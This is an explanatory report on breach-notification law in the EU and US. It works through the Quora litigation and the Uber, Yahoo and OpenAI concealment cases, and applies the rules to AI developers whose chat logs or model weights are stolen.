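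A vote planned for the end of June did not take place because Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to the trade association AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). The governments agreed on a position on 21 October. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that it contains the high-risk threshold and the 96-hour deadline, and that it replaces the Commission's single European entry point with one in each country. The national entry points would also take reports under the EU's cybersecurity laws. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) adds that there would be an information point at EU level.

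The change disappoints businesses that operate across borders. FEDMA's *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026), an industry statement from June, called a single entry point for breach notifications "essential". A company with an incident in six countries would gain less from six national portals than from a single entry point, even if the portals all worked the same way.

The EDPB published a common notification template in June 2026, before the bill had passed, and Parliament and the Council both expect to build on the EDPB's work. According to CENTR's *EU policy update June 2026* (2026), under the draft report by Parliament's industry and civil liberties committees, the Commission would adopt templates drafted by the EDPB. Under the Council's May draft, the Commission could choose whether to adopt them.

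Parliament has not agreed its position. The privacy group noyb reviewed more than 1,000 amendments to the data-protection and cookie rules alone for its *Ranking* (2026) of members. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which it can start negotiating with the Council. In March, the EU's heads of government asked for the simplification laws to be agreed by the end of 2026, but this one will miss that date. As of December 2026, the existing threshold and 72-hour deadline still apply.

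### Other deadlines

A single theft can start several deadlines, each with its own trigger. NIS2 is the EU's cybersecurity directive for sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure, and DORA is its regulation on the digital resilience of financial firms. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies to disclose serious cyber incidents. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA, 2022) will require operators of critical infrastructure to report to the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA.

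| Rule | Time allowed | What starts the deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR today | 72 hours, where feasible | Awareness of a personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Supervisory authority |
| GDPR in the Council's position | 96 hours, where feasible | Awareness of a breach likely to put people at high risk | Supervisory authority, through a national entry point |
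| NIS2 | 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for a fuller notification, then one month for a final report | Awareness of a significant incident; the month runs from the fuller notification | National incident response team or cybersecurity authority |
| DORA | 4 hours for a first notification, then 72 hours for an interim report and one month for a final one | Classification of the incident as major; each later period runs from the previous report | Financial supervisor |
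| SEC rule | Four business days | The company's finding that the incident is material to investors | The public, through a securities filing |
| California, from 2026 | 30 days | Discovery of the breach, or notice of it | Affected residents; the attorney general too if there are more than 500 |
| CIRCIA | 72 hours, or 24 hours after a ransom payment | Reasonable belief that a covered incident has occurred; the payment itself | CISA |

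The rules differ most in how much control the company has over when the deadline starts to run. Under the SEC's rule, the four days begin only when the company decides that the incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A company could put off that decision, so the SEC requires it to decide without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. DORA has a similar problem, because the bank itself classifies the incident as major. Its rules therefore also require the first notification within 24 hours of awareness in the normal case, though a bank that classifies the incident later than that gets four hours from classification.

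The short deadlines work because the first report needs little information. An early warning under NIS2 mainly has to indicate whether the incident looks malicious and whether it could affect other countries. A bank's first notification also needs few details. The longer American deadlines are for notifying consumers or investors, who cannot do much with incomplete information and may act on wrong information. A rule for AI developers could therefore require a fast report to officials and a slower one to the public.

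Some of these rules could also cover a theft of weights that the GDPR does not. The Commission's 2024 implementing rules under NIS2 apply to cloud and data-centre providers, among others, and treat an incident as significant if it can lead to the exfiltration of the company's trade secrets. Weights that a developer keeps secret would very likely qualify. If the developer counts as a cloud provider, it would have to give an early warning within 24 hours, even if the model had memorised no personal data. It is less clear whether selling access to a model makes a company a cloud provider, and a developer that rents all its computing could argue that it is not one.

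The SEC's rule can apply to stolen weights because investors in a listed AI company would care about the loss of its leading model, and the filing would be public. But the rule covers only listed companies and is meant to protect shareholders. A very large company could correctly conclude that losing a dangerous but commercially minor model was not material.

CIRCIA may become the broadest of the American rules. CISA's draft, published in April 2024, would cover larger companies in 16 sectors, including information technology, and would require a report when an incident causes a substantial loss of confidentiality. Copying model weights could count as such a loss. The law's deadlines don't apply until a final rule takes effect. Congress wanted that rule by October 2025, but CISA then moved its target to May 2026.

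## What a breach notice must say, and how Quora's was used in court

The rules on what a breach notice must contain are short, and most call for more information than a company usually has in the first few days. Quora, a question-and-answer website, lost data from about 100 million accounts in 2018 and e-mailed its users three days after discovering the breach. The e-mail admitted that the investigation was unfinished. Two years later, a federal judge in California treated that admission as one reason a jury should hear a user's claim for damages.

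### What the rules require

The GDPR can require a company to write two notices about the same breach, one to the supervisory authority and one to the people at high risk. Under Article 33(3), the notice to the authority must at least describe the nature of the breach, its likely consequences and the measures taken or proposed, and give a contact point. Where possible, it must also give the categories and approximate numbers of people and records affected. Article 34(2) requires the notice to individuals to describe the breach "in clear and plain language" and cover the same points, but does not require the categories or numbers.

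Read literally, that would let a company warn someone that a thief has their data without saying which data. In practice, the company could hardly explain the likely consequences without saying what was taken. Under the recitals, the warning should also recommend precautions, and the EDPB's guidelines advise sending it separately from newsletters and other messages so that people don't miss it.

California also regulates the layout. Since 2016 a notice must be titled "Notice of Data Breach" and arrange its contents under five prescribed headings. They cover the incident itself, the data the thief reached ("What Information Was Involved"), the company's response, the steps open to the reader ("What You Can Do") and where to learn more. The type must be at least 10-point. The company must state its name and contact details, list the types of personal information involved, describe the incident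 in general terms, give at least a rough date for the breach if it can, and mention any delay the police requested. If the thief got Social Security or driving licence numbers, the notice must include contact details for the main credit bureaus, and a company that was the source of the breach must offer at least a year of free identity-theft protection.

California requires the notice to include dates, which Article 34 does not mention, but it does not require the company to estimate the consequences, as Article 34 does. California also requires the heading "What You Can Do" but leaves the advice under it largely to the sender's discretion.

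A notice can include everything the law requires and still be hard to use. *You "Might" Be Affected* (2019), by Yixin Zou, Shawn Danino, Kaiwen Sun and Florian Schaub, analysed 161 notices that companies had sent to consumers. The notices were long and required advanced reading skills. Many played down or obscured the chance that the reader was affected. They often gave advice in long paragraphs instead of lists, with little indication of which steps were urgent or how well they worked. The study examined only the texts of the notices, so it doesn't show how many recipients gave up or did nothing.

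The word "might" in their title points to a difficulty for the sender. A company that writes "your data may have been affected" could be minimising a theft it knows about or accurately reporting that it isn't sure yet, and the reader can't tell which.

### The e-mail of 3 December 2018

Quora learned on 30 November 2018 that an outsider had broken into its platform about six months earlier, and it e-mailed the affected users on 3 December. Neither side disputed these dates. They come from *Conner v. Quora, Inc* (2020), a ruling by Judge Beth Labson Freeman of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which other courts and lawyers also cite as *Huynh v. Quora, Inc* (2020). (The plaintiff's name was actually Connor.)

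The users' data was exposed for about 184 days, from the end of May until Quora discovered the breach on 30 November, and for three more days before Quora told them. A notification deadline applies only to those last three days, less than 2% of the total. Writing to everyone within an hour of the discovery would have cut the users' time without a warning from about 187 days to 184, and taking all of the 30 days that California now allows would have extended it to 214.

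In the e-mail, Quora warned each recipient that "information of yours may have been compromised". It said this might include names, e-mail and IP addresses, user IDs, encrypted passwords, account settings and "personalization data", as well as data imported from other networks the user had linked to Quora, such as contacts, interests and access tokens (the credentials that let one service connect to another). Quora said it was logging out all users who might be affected and invalidating their passwords, and it advised people who had used the same password elsewhere to change it. It "believe[d]" it had found the root cause, but the investigation was "ongoing" and the company was still working "to gain a full understanding of what happened".

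Most of this would fit under the California headings. The list of data was fairly full, and users could act immediately on the advice about reused passwords. The notice was weaker on what had happened and on the consequences. None of the passages the judge quoted describes what a thief could do with the data, which the GDPR would require in a warning to individuals. All four people who later became plaintiffs received the same e-mail, which listed what might have been taken from any affected account rather than what had been taken from theirs.

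California's statute may not have required Quora to send the e-mail. Quora's passwords were encrypted, so the stolen e-mail addresses probably did not count as login details under that law. The statute does not protect any of the other types of data on the list. A user might have sent medical details in a private message, but Quora would have had to search the messages to find out. If that reading is right, Quora quickly told its users more than California law required.

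### The claim that the notice was late

Alexander Huynh, a Quora user in Piedmont, California, sued on 18 December 2018, 15 days after the e-mail. According to Legal Newsline's *California Quora user files suit over 2018 security breach*, he relied on the California Customer Records Act, the part of the Civil Code that contains the breach notification law. He alleged that Quora had failed to protect its users' data and to give them sufficient and timely notice. Two other users, Jeri Connor and Erica Cooper, filed a suit three days later. The judge joined the cases in February 2019, according to the docket in Justia's *Cooper et al v. Quora, Inc* (2018).

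On 19 December 2019 the judge dismissed part of the second amended complaint. The *Consolidated Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2020), filed two months later, left out the Customer Records Act claim. In it, Huynh, Cooper, Connor and a fourth user, Rick Musgrave, sued for unfair competition, negligence, breach of confidence and breach of contract. They still complained that the notice had been late and incomplete, but lateness was no longer a separate claim. On 1 June 2020 the judge let only the negligence and unfair-competition claims proceed. When she later examined the evidence, nobody was asking her to decide whether three days was too long.

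A late-notice claim against Quora would have been hard to win. In 2018, California law did not yet set a deadline in days. Courts have also required plaintiffs who sue over late notice to show harm from the delay itself, separate from the harm done by the theft. One ruling reproduced by the law firm Severson & Werson, which relies on an earlier case against the software company Adobe, found that customers who could not point to any extra injury from the wait had no claim. Another ruling in the firm's collection compares a ten-day delay by Sony with a delay of nearly five months by Solara Medical Supplies. Sony's customers lost because they had not explained how the delay had hurt them. Solara's customers were allowed to proceed because they alleged that the delay had kept them from protecting themselves against identity theft.

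Quora's users would have had to identify a harm they suffered between the discovery on 30 November and the notice on 3 December that an earlier e-mail would have prevented. Harm from the six months before the discovery would not have counted, because a company cannot send a notice about a breach it has not found. Users could still argue that Quora should have found the breach sooner, but that is a complaint about its security rather than its notice.

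The plaintiffs had a stronger argument about completeness. They alleged that more than fourteen months after the e-mail, Quora had still not told anyone exactly whose data the thief had taken or which data, and had resisted their requests for documents by citing a criminal investigation. Part of their evidence was weak, because the complaint quoted a company blog post from December 2018 to show that Quora was "still" notifying people in February 2020. But the e-mail had promised a fuller understanding, and according to the plaintiffs, Quora never shared one.

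No rule clearly required Quora to send users a second notice. The GDPR lets a company notify the supervisory authority in phases, but Article 34, which covers notice to the people affected, has no matching provision. California does not require a second notice when the investigation ends.

### An hour a day as harm

Three of the four plaintiffs withdrew during 2020, including Musgrave, the only one who had reported an actual fraud. He alleged that someone had opened a credit card in his name and taken about $7,000 from his bank account. The remaining plaintiff, Connor, lived in Colorado and did not claim that anyone had stolen her identity. Her case was about the precautions she had taken. In January 2019, a month after the e-mail, she bought a credit-monitoring service, apparently for $39.90 a month based on the receipt, and kept it for five months. She also testified that she typically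 spent an hour a day checking her credit.

Quora asked for summary judgment, a ruling that ends a claim without a trial because no reasonable jury could find for the other side. The judge doesn't weigh the evidence at that stage and has to give the plaintiff the benefit of the doubt. Quora conceded, for this motion only, that the thief had taken everything Connor believed was stolen, and it didn't contest that its security had been careless. It argued that she had suffered no harm the law recognises, that the breach had not caused whatever she had suffered, and that it owed her no duty in negligence for purely financial losses.

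A negligence claim in California requires "appreciable, nonspeculative, present harm." Quora relied on a 2000 decision in which the state supreme court held that homeowners could not recover damages from their builders for construction defects that had not yet caused damage. On this view, users could not recover damages for the theft of an e-mail address that no one had misused.

Judge Freeman preferred to compare data theft to toxic exposure. Since 1993 California has let people exposed to toxic chemicals recover the cost of medical check-ups before they fall ill, if the check-ups are reasonable and necessary. Federal judges had already extended this rule to credit monitoring after data thefts, and she followed them. She distinguished the older decisions that had gone the other way, most of which involved stolen laptops or disk drives. Those thieves may have wanted only the hardware, while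 hackers usually want the data. She found that the money and time Connor spent both counted as harm.

The amounts were small but not trivial. Five months at $39.90 a month comes to $199.50. An hour a day over the same period is about 150 hours, close to the 175 hours that Skinner's victims needed to repair an identity theft that had already happened. The complaint had described Connor as checking her accounts "on a near-weekly basis", so a jury might have doubted the hour a day, and the question would have been the jury's to decide.

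Other judges disagreed about this kind of harm. IAPP's *Judge rules Facebook must face data breach lawsuit on security, not damages* describes a decision by William Alsup, of the same federal court, on a September 2018 breach that affected 29 million Facebook users. He ruled that credit-monitoring costs did not support a class action for damages, but let the users sue to make Facebook improve its security. The result in Quora's case was almost the reverse. No California appeal court had settled the question when Freeman ruled, and a federal trial judge's view of state law does not bind other courts.

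### How the judge used the e-mail

Quora's best argument was that Connor had no good reason to blame this breach in particular. Equifax, the credit bureau, and TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs marketplace, had already lost data about her, and she conceded to Quora's lawyer that some of it was probably more sensitive than what Quora lost. She bought the monitoring service after seeing a pop-up advertisement, although she already had access to free services. Asked what was different about Quora, she first said she had no idea, then called it "the straw that kind of broke the camel's back".

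The judge thought a jury could accept this. The breach did not have to be the worst she had suffered, only a substantial factor in her decision. The timing supported her, since she received the e-mail in December and bought the service in January. A jury could reasonably infer that without the e-mail she would have ignored the advertisement. The notice therefore helped the plaintiff show causation, because it established when her worry began and linked it to Quora.

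The parties also disagreed about whether paying for protection was a sensible reaction to the loss of an encrypted password. Connor's expert, David Sun, testified that someone could use the stolen IP addresses and device details to work out where she had been and which phones she had owned, and perhaps use that to get past a phone company's checks. Quora's expert disagreed. The judge found that a jury should decide. She cited the words "believe[d]" and "ongoing" in Quora's e-mail, and its phrase about gaining a full understanding, and wrote that a user could reasonably conclude from them that the severity of the breach "was still unknown". If Quora didn't know how bad the theft was, it would be hard to call a user unreasonable for preparing for something worse.

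The wording was only one of her grounds. She also cited Sun's evidence and several rulings that accepted credit monitoring as reasonable after other breaches, so she might have reached the same result if Quora had worded the e-mail more confidently. But Quora could not rely in court on the modest list of stolen data, because it had warned users in the notice that the list came from an unfinished investigation.

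### The duty to users, and the claim for a fuller notice

The dispute about duty depended on the economic loss rule, which generally leaves purely financial losses to contract law. The rule has exceptions, including personal injury, property damage and a "special relationship" between the parties. California courts decide whether a special relationship exists by weighing six factors, including how far the transaction was meant to affect the plaintiff and how far liability would prevent future harm.

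Judge Freeman found that Connor's evidence favoured Connor on all six factors. On the first, the judge changed her earlier view and held that Quora's users were a class that the transaction was meant to affect, because Quora required their details before opening an account and its privacy policy assured them that it had safeguards in place.

The judge also considered Quora's apology under the factor of moral blame. The e-mail had acknowledged that Quora was responsible for keeping the data safe and had failed. Its chief executive, Adam D'Angelo, wrote much the same in a blog post that day. The judge noted that Quora had apologised within days, but she weighed this against evidence that the breach had gone unnoticed for months. She treated the admission as support for Connor, because a company that accepts a responsibility and then fails to meet it is open to blame.

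The unfair-competition claim was the only one left that could have changed the notice itself. Through it, Connor sought a court order requiring Quora to tell users exactly what the thief had taken and to adopt standard security practices. The judge found enough evidence that Connor had lost money to let her bring the claim, but rejected it because federal courts grant such orders only when damages would not be an adequate remedy, and Connor was already seeking damages for the same conduct. The judge made no finding that Quora's notice had been adequate.

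The judge had also refused to give Connor more time to investigate how much the thief took. In her view, the answer didn't affect the harm Connor described or its cause, because the harm was Connor's reaction to the e-mail. The result is a little odd, because uncertainty about the theft helped Connor get past summary judgment, while the same ruling took away her best means of resolving it.

The litigation therefore set no deadline for breach notices and no rule about what they must say. The issues at summary judgment were whether Quora owed its users a duty of care, whether spending an hour a day and paying for a subscription count as harm, and whether a jury could find that the breach caused them.

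### After the ruling

Lexis Legal News (2021) reported in January that the suit was down to one plaintiff and one claim. Quora then asked to search the devices that Connor had used to visit its site, to examine her digital "hygiene". Its theory was that if she was careless with her own phone, her troubles might have other causes and she might not care much about data security. Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins refused in his *Order on Discovery Dispute as to Forensic Inspection of Plaintiff's Electronic Devices* (2021), calling the request a "fishing expedition". Quora had not specified who would do the search, what they would look for or who would pay.

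Later that month Judge Freeman declined to overturn his decision. According to Law Street Media's *Quora Not Permitted Forensic Exam of Plaintiff's Electronic Devices in Data Breach*, the two sides were due to argue between June and September 2021 whether Connor could represent other users, and a trial was planned for the summer of 2022. Press coverage seems to stop there, with no report of a verdict or settlement.

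The class mattered more to Quora than Connor's $200 because, according to the complaint, the breach affected about 37 million users in the United States. But each class member would probably have had to show that they took some precaution of their own, and most people who received the e-mail presumably changed a password or did nothing.

### What a careful lawyer would learn from it

An early notice is uncertain because the company doesn't yet know all the facts, and this ruling let a plaintiff use that uncertainty. A company's lawyer could conclude that it is safer to wait until the investigation is finished, or to write as little as the statute allows. But under the Solara ruling, a five-month delay in sending the notice can itself be grounds for a claim.

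A late notice is probably riskier for a company than an early one. Plaintiffs can sue for the costs of a breach in either case, so waiting would not have spared Quora the negligence claim. It would have added a late-notice claim and left users with reused passwords exposed for longer. An early notice only gives plaintiffs some helpful phrases for a case they could bring anyway. It may look riskier than it is because the company's lawyers will see those phrases quoted in a judgment, while the harm that a prompt warning prevented is hard to measure.

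How courts judge lateness also affects the choice. In the law review article *Avoiding the Siren Call of the Clock in "Unreasonable Delay" Data Breach*, Yahng (2025) argues that judges should examine how the company investigated and responded rather than rely on the number of days. This would be fairer to a company that spent six weeks working out whom to warn. But a company could not know for certain whether it had been on time until a judge had reviewed its investigation, perhaps years later. The company would also hold most of the evidence.

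Sending a second notice would solve more of the problem than delaying the first. Quora could have written again once it knew what the thief had taken from each account. It evidently could find this out, because an employee searched a backup database for Connor's data during the lawsuit. A user who learned that she had lost only an e-mail address and an encrypted password would have had less reason to keep paying for credit monitoring, and a jury would have had less reason to make Quora reimburse her.

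Under CIRCIA, the reporting law for critical infrastructure, Congress barred anyone from using a company's report to the federal cybersecurity agency as evidence against it in court, though plaintiffs may still prove the same facts by other means. The same protection would be impractical for a notice to users, who already have it in their inboxes. A company can therefore be franker with an agency than with the public, which is another reason to ask for the fast, uncertain report to go to the agency.

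The ruling is more worrying for an AI developer that loses its chat logs than it was for Quora. The developer's users also hand over information relying on a privacy policy, so the reasoning about a special relationship would carry over easily. But the developer's notice would be vaguer. Quora could list the fields in its database, while a developer that has lost free text cannot know on the third day what each user had typed, and would have to write that "your conversations" may have been taken. Users could then justify many precautions, especially if they don't remember what they typed. The notice could reduce the precautions they can justify by telling them how to download and check their own histories, the closest thing to an individual list that a developer could offer in the first week.

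Someone she wrote about, such as a former husband whose debts appear in her conversations, has a weaker position because he never opened an account or relied on the privacy policy. He might still persuade a judge to recognise a special relationship, since no single factor is decisive, but he would lack the factor that Judge Freeman discussed most.

If the thief took only model weights, the developer would have little to write under California's headings "What Information Was Involved" and "What You Can Do". Lawsuits would do little to improve the notice. The economic loss rule would probably block a claim by someone who lost money to a criminal using the stolen model, because that person would have no special relationship with the developer. Someone physically hurt would avoid that rule but would still have to show that the theft caused the injury, despite the criminal's own choices. Shareholders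 are the most likely to sue over what the developer wrote and when, and their complaint would be about the share price.

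## When delay is lawful, and when it becomes concealment

A company that knows whom to warn and what to write may still have a good reason to wait. The police may be close to finding the thief, or other companies' machines may still have the flaw the thief used. Breach laws allow delay for such reasons, but they differ on who judges the reasons, how long the delay can last, and whether the company must notify a public authority in the meantime.

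### The grounds for waiting

| Ground for waiting | Who decides | How long | Does an authority hear in the meantime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: notice would impede a criminal investigation | A law enforcement agency | Until the agency finds that notice will do no harm | The police already know; the attorney general may not |
| California: the company is still determining the scope or restoring its system | The company | As long as necessary | No |
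| SEC rule: disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety | The US Attorney General | Up to 30 days, then up to 30 more; in extraordinary circumstances a final 60, for national security only | Yes, the FBI and the SEC |
| GDPR, Article 34(3): encryption protects the data, later action has removed the high risk, or individual notices would take disproportionate effort | The company, though the supervisory authority can overrule it | Indefinitely, but the last case requires a public announcement instead | Yes, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
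| GDPR recitals: early disclosure could hamper an investigation | The company, on police advice | Until notice would no longer harm the investigation | Yes, unless a risk to people is unlikely |

In FindLaw's text of the California statute, a law enforcement agency can put a hold on notice just by determining that it "will impede a criminal investigation". The hold needs no judge's approval and has no end date, though the company must notify people promptly once the agency lifts it. The hold can also delay notice to the state's attorney general. A company that notifies more than 500 Californians must send the attorney general a sample of the notice, but the 15-day deadline starts only once it has notified them, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

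Determining the scope of a breach is a looser ground for delay, because the company needs nobody's permission. Another law firm, Mintz, still lists it as a reason for delay under the 30-day limit that took effect in January. A developer that had lost chat logs would have a strong case for delay, since it would first have to search them for the data the statute lists. If the search took two months, nobody outside the company would review the delay unless the attorney general or a plaintiff later challenged it.

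Article 34(3) of the GDPR removes the duty to write to individuals rather than delaying it, and does not affect the report to the supervisory authority. The recital on police investigations does allow the company to delay warning people, but under the EDPB's guidelines, it should inform them promptly once doing so would no longer endanger the investigation.

Article 23 lets EU countries pass laws that restrict some GDPR duties for the sake of national security or criminal investigations. They may restrict the duty to tell individuals about a breach, but not the duty to report it to the supervisory authority. The drafters evidently accepted that a police investigation might sometimes justify delaying notice to the people affected, but saw no similar reason to delay the report to the authority.

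### Permission from the Attorney General

The SEC's four-day rule for listed companies has the strictest procedure for delay. A company sends its request to the FBI, according to the legal news service JD Supra. Mondaq's *Corp Fin Issues New CDIs on Delaying Form 8-Ks* adds that the Attorney General's decision must reach the SEC in writing before the filing is due. A company that gets no answer in time must still disclose the breach.

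Under the Department of Justice's *Material Cybersecurity Incident Delay Determinations* (2023), the test for delay is whether publishing the news would endanger the public. The danger of the incident itself is not enough. A catastrophic breach can therefore fail the test, while a smaller one might pass because the attackers used a method nobody yet knows how to block. The department also notes that prompt publication often helps national security.

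Companies seem to have used the provision rarely. AT&T, apparently the first, learned in April 2024 that hackers had copied records of its mobile customers' calls and texts, mostly from 2022. According to an FBI statement quoted in Daring Fireball's *AT&T Only Learned of Massive 2022 Data Breach This April* (2024), AT&T contacted the bureau before deciding whether the breach was material. The Justice Department approved delays on 9 May and 5 June, according to AT&T's filing, which a US senator quoted in a letter to the Attorney General (Grassley, 2024). AT&T disclosed the breach on 12 July, 64 days after the first approval. Until then, its customers did not know to guard against callers who knew whom they had been phoning.

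The network equipment maker F5 is a closer parallel to an AI developer. In August 2025, it discovered that state-backed hackers had copied some of its source code and information about flaws it had not yet fixed. The Justice Department approved a delay in September, and F5 disclosed the breach in October, together with software updates for its customers. The delay gave F5 time to make the stolen information less useful. A developer whose weights are stolen cannot disable the copy with an update, so it would need a different justification for delay, such as a real chance that investigators could find the copy before the thief passed it on.

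The delay provision may not last. Five banking and securities groups petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to rescind the disclosure item that contains it, and SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S K* (2026) cites the petition again. If the SEC agreed, the four-day duty would also end, so a listed company would no longer need the Attorney General's permission to wait.

### Uber and the hackers' contract

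Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, did not ask anyone for permission to delay notification. The facts of his case come from *USA v. Sullivan* (McKeown, 2025), the federal appeals court opinion that upheld his convictions.

In 2014 a hacker found a login key in code that was publicly visible on GitHub, a site where programmers store their work, and used it to download the details of tens of thousands of Uber drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began to investigate Uber's security. Joe Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor of computer crime, joined the company the next year and testified to the FTC about how it encrypted data. In October 2016, hackers got in again in almost the same way and took the unencrypted names and driving licence numbers of about 600,000 people. *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive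 Joe Sullivan* (Dissent, 2025) reports that the hackers stole personal details of 57 million customers in all.

Nobody at Uber told the FTC about the breach. Sullivan and his staff tracked down the hackers and paid them $100,000 through the company's bug bounty programme, which normally rewards researchers for reporting flaws. In return, the hackers promised to delete the data and signed a non-disclosure agreement that described the break-in as research and did not mention the download. Sullivan told the chief executive, but not the general counsel, about the agreement. He also approved new statements to the FTC that the data was encrypted. In 2017 he told Uber's next chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, that the hackers had downloaded nothing. Khosrowshahi learned the truth, fired Sullivan and announced the breach.

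A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision of a felony, concealing a serious crime one knows about instead of reporting it. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation in 2023. The appeals court upheld the convictions in March 2025 and refused to rehear the case that November. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in its *Order List* (2026) of 29 June.

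Neither conviction was for missing a notification deadline. The states pursued Uber for failing to warn its drivers, and the company paid them $148 million in 2018 to settle. The obstruction charge required a pending federal proceeding and a deliberate attempt to impede it.

Sullivan argued that a person who has no duty to speak can't commit obstruction by staying silent. The court did not decide the point, because both sides accepted that Uber had a duty to tell the FTC. The court reasoned that any jury that found Sullivan had withheld information on purpose must also have found that he caused Uber to break that duty. The ruling therefore leaves open whether an employee who merely stays silent commits obstruction when the company has no duty to report.

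On misprision, Sullivan argued that the agreement had authorised the hackers' access after the fact, so there was no felony to report. The court replied that whether access is authorised is determined when it happens. Otherwise, McKeown pointed out, a thief could download data, demand a ransom, and insist on a contract that made the theft legal.

A developer whose weights are stolen could face the same temptation to pay the thief to delete the copy and sign an agreement, then treat the matter as closed. The theft would still be a crime. The developer could not check that the thief had deleted every copy, so it would be staying silent about a risk that might still exist.

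### Yahoo's 21 months

Yahoo's silence about a data breach was costly even though its managers invented no cover story. SEC (2018) describes how Yahoo's security team learned, within days of a December 2014 intrusion, that Russian hackers had stolen the usernames, e-mail addresses, phone numbers, birthdates, encrypted passwords and security questions of hundreds of millions of accounts. The team called this data the company's "crown jewels". Senior managers and the legal department received reports of the theft, but investors did not, and Yahoo's filings continued to describe data breaches as something that might happen.

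Yahoo disclosed the breach in September 2016, when it was about to sell its main business to Verizon. The delay was about 21 months, though the SEC's press release says more than two years. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2018), Yahoo's share price fell about 3% and Verizon cut its purchase price by $350 million. In April 2018 the SEC imposed a $35 million penalty, a tenth of that price cut, and Yahoo neither admitted nor denied the findings.

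The SEC mainly faulted Yahoo for not properly investigating the theft or considering whether investors needed to know, and for not telling its auditors or outside lawyers. Steven Peikin, then co-director of enforcement, said the agency does not "second-guess good faith exercises of judgment" about disclosure. Under that approach, a company that examines a breach carefully and wrongly decides to stay silent is much safer than one that never makes a decision.

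This standard is fair to a company facing a hard choice, but it leaves the choice to the party with the most to lose from disclosure. It also helps only if someone eventually finds out about the breach. The SEC could examine Yahoo's reasoning because the breach had become public.

### OpenAI's internal forum

In the nearest known case at an AI company, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's technology. The hacker took neither model weights nor users' conversations, and did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 and also told the board, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024). The public learned of the breach in July 2024 from a New York Times report, which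 appears in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

Two people familiar with the incident told the newspaper the executives' reasons. The hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The executives also took the hacker for a private individual with "no known ties" to any foreign government, and so saw no danger to national security. OpenAI did not inform the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

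There were some good reasons not to announce the breach. The models of 2023 were far weaker than today's, and the thief did not have them. Even a year later, Daniela Amodei, the president of the rival company Anthropic, told the newspaper that the theft of her company's latest technology would probably not do society great harm. An announcement might also have drawn other hackers to the forum.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the safety of future models at OpenAI, took the theft more seriously. After the breach, he wrote to the board that the company was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. He said OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 for leaking other information, and he called the dismissal politically motivated. The company said his security concerns had not led to it. *OpenAI's Undisclosed Security Breach* (2024), a statement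 by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, argued that the company's silence cast doubt on its accountability. Later that month, five senators wrote to OpenAI to ask about its safety and security practices.

The judgement about the hacker is the weakest part of the company's reasoning. "No known ties" to a government means only that OpenAI had not found any, and it had not asked the FBI, which might have known more. Even a hacker with no such ties could sell what he stole.

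Even so, the decision probably broke none of the laws discussed above. Engineers are unlikely to have posted the items on California's list, such as Social Security numbers, in a technical forum. An employee's messages are personal data under the GDPR, but the regulation probably did not cover the staff forum of OpenAI, an American company that opened its Dublin office only later in 2023. If the same theft happened now and included posts by Dublin staff, OpenAI would have to assess the risk to those employees, and any report would be about them rather than the technology. The SEC's rule did not apply because OpenAI was not a listed company and the rule took effect only in December 2023.

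Sullivan's crimes are not a good fit either. The FTC opened an inquiry into OpenAI in July 2023, after the staff meeting, and press reports of the intrusion accuse the company of silence, not of misleading an investigator. The misprision statute punishes someone who "conceals and does not as soon as possible make known" a felony. Courts have generally required some act of concealment beyond failing to report, and telling the whole staff is close to the opposite of concealment.

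OpenAI probably had no duty to notify anyone, so it needed no legal ground for delay. Its reported reasons would not have met the tests anyway. The executives reportedly thought nobody outside the company needed to know, but the police and Attorney General provisions require a finding that telling people would do harm. Neither the police nor the Attorney General could have made that finding about an intrusion they had not heard of.

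### Telling the government first

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They disclosed that the weaknesses existed and advised everyone to move to newer encryption standards that are not affected, but withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

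Nobody had stolen anything, and the statement cites no law that required the report. The case is useful because the companies treated telling officials and telling the public as separate decisions, which OpenAI had made together in 2023. They told officials before the details were safe to make public. Their reason for secrecy was also the kind that counts under the Justice Department's test, since publishing the methods could help attackers before banks and governments had replaced the vulnerable systems.

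The secrecy had drawbacks. The National Security Agency had already urged a faster switch on 2 December, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets. People who get only a partial warning have to guess at the rest. Outsiders also can't check whether the companies reported "promptly", because the companies have withheld the dates.

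The episode is weak evidence of how either company would handle a theft of its own weights, because reporting a theft means admitting a security failure, whereas finding a flaw in widely used cryptography shows what a company's models can do. The pressure to stay silent is strongest when a company has a security failure to report, as Yahoo and Uber did.

### Waiting to tell the public and waiting to tell an authority

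Most good reasons for delay involve keeping information from an attacker. A public notice can warn a thief that the police are watching, or point other criminals to a flaw that is still open. A confidential report to the right official avoids both risks, unless the official's agency leaks it. Uncertainty about the facts is not a good reason to delay reporting to an authority either, since the first report can be incomplete.

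Agencies have security failures of their own. CISA, which will receive the CIRCIA reports, had to take two of its systems offline after hackers broke in early in 2024. That risk is a good reason to leave technical details of the vulnerability out of the first report, but not to withhold the report altogether, since an agency needs little more than the fact of the theft, a rough date and a telephone number to start asking questions.

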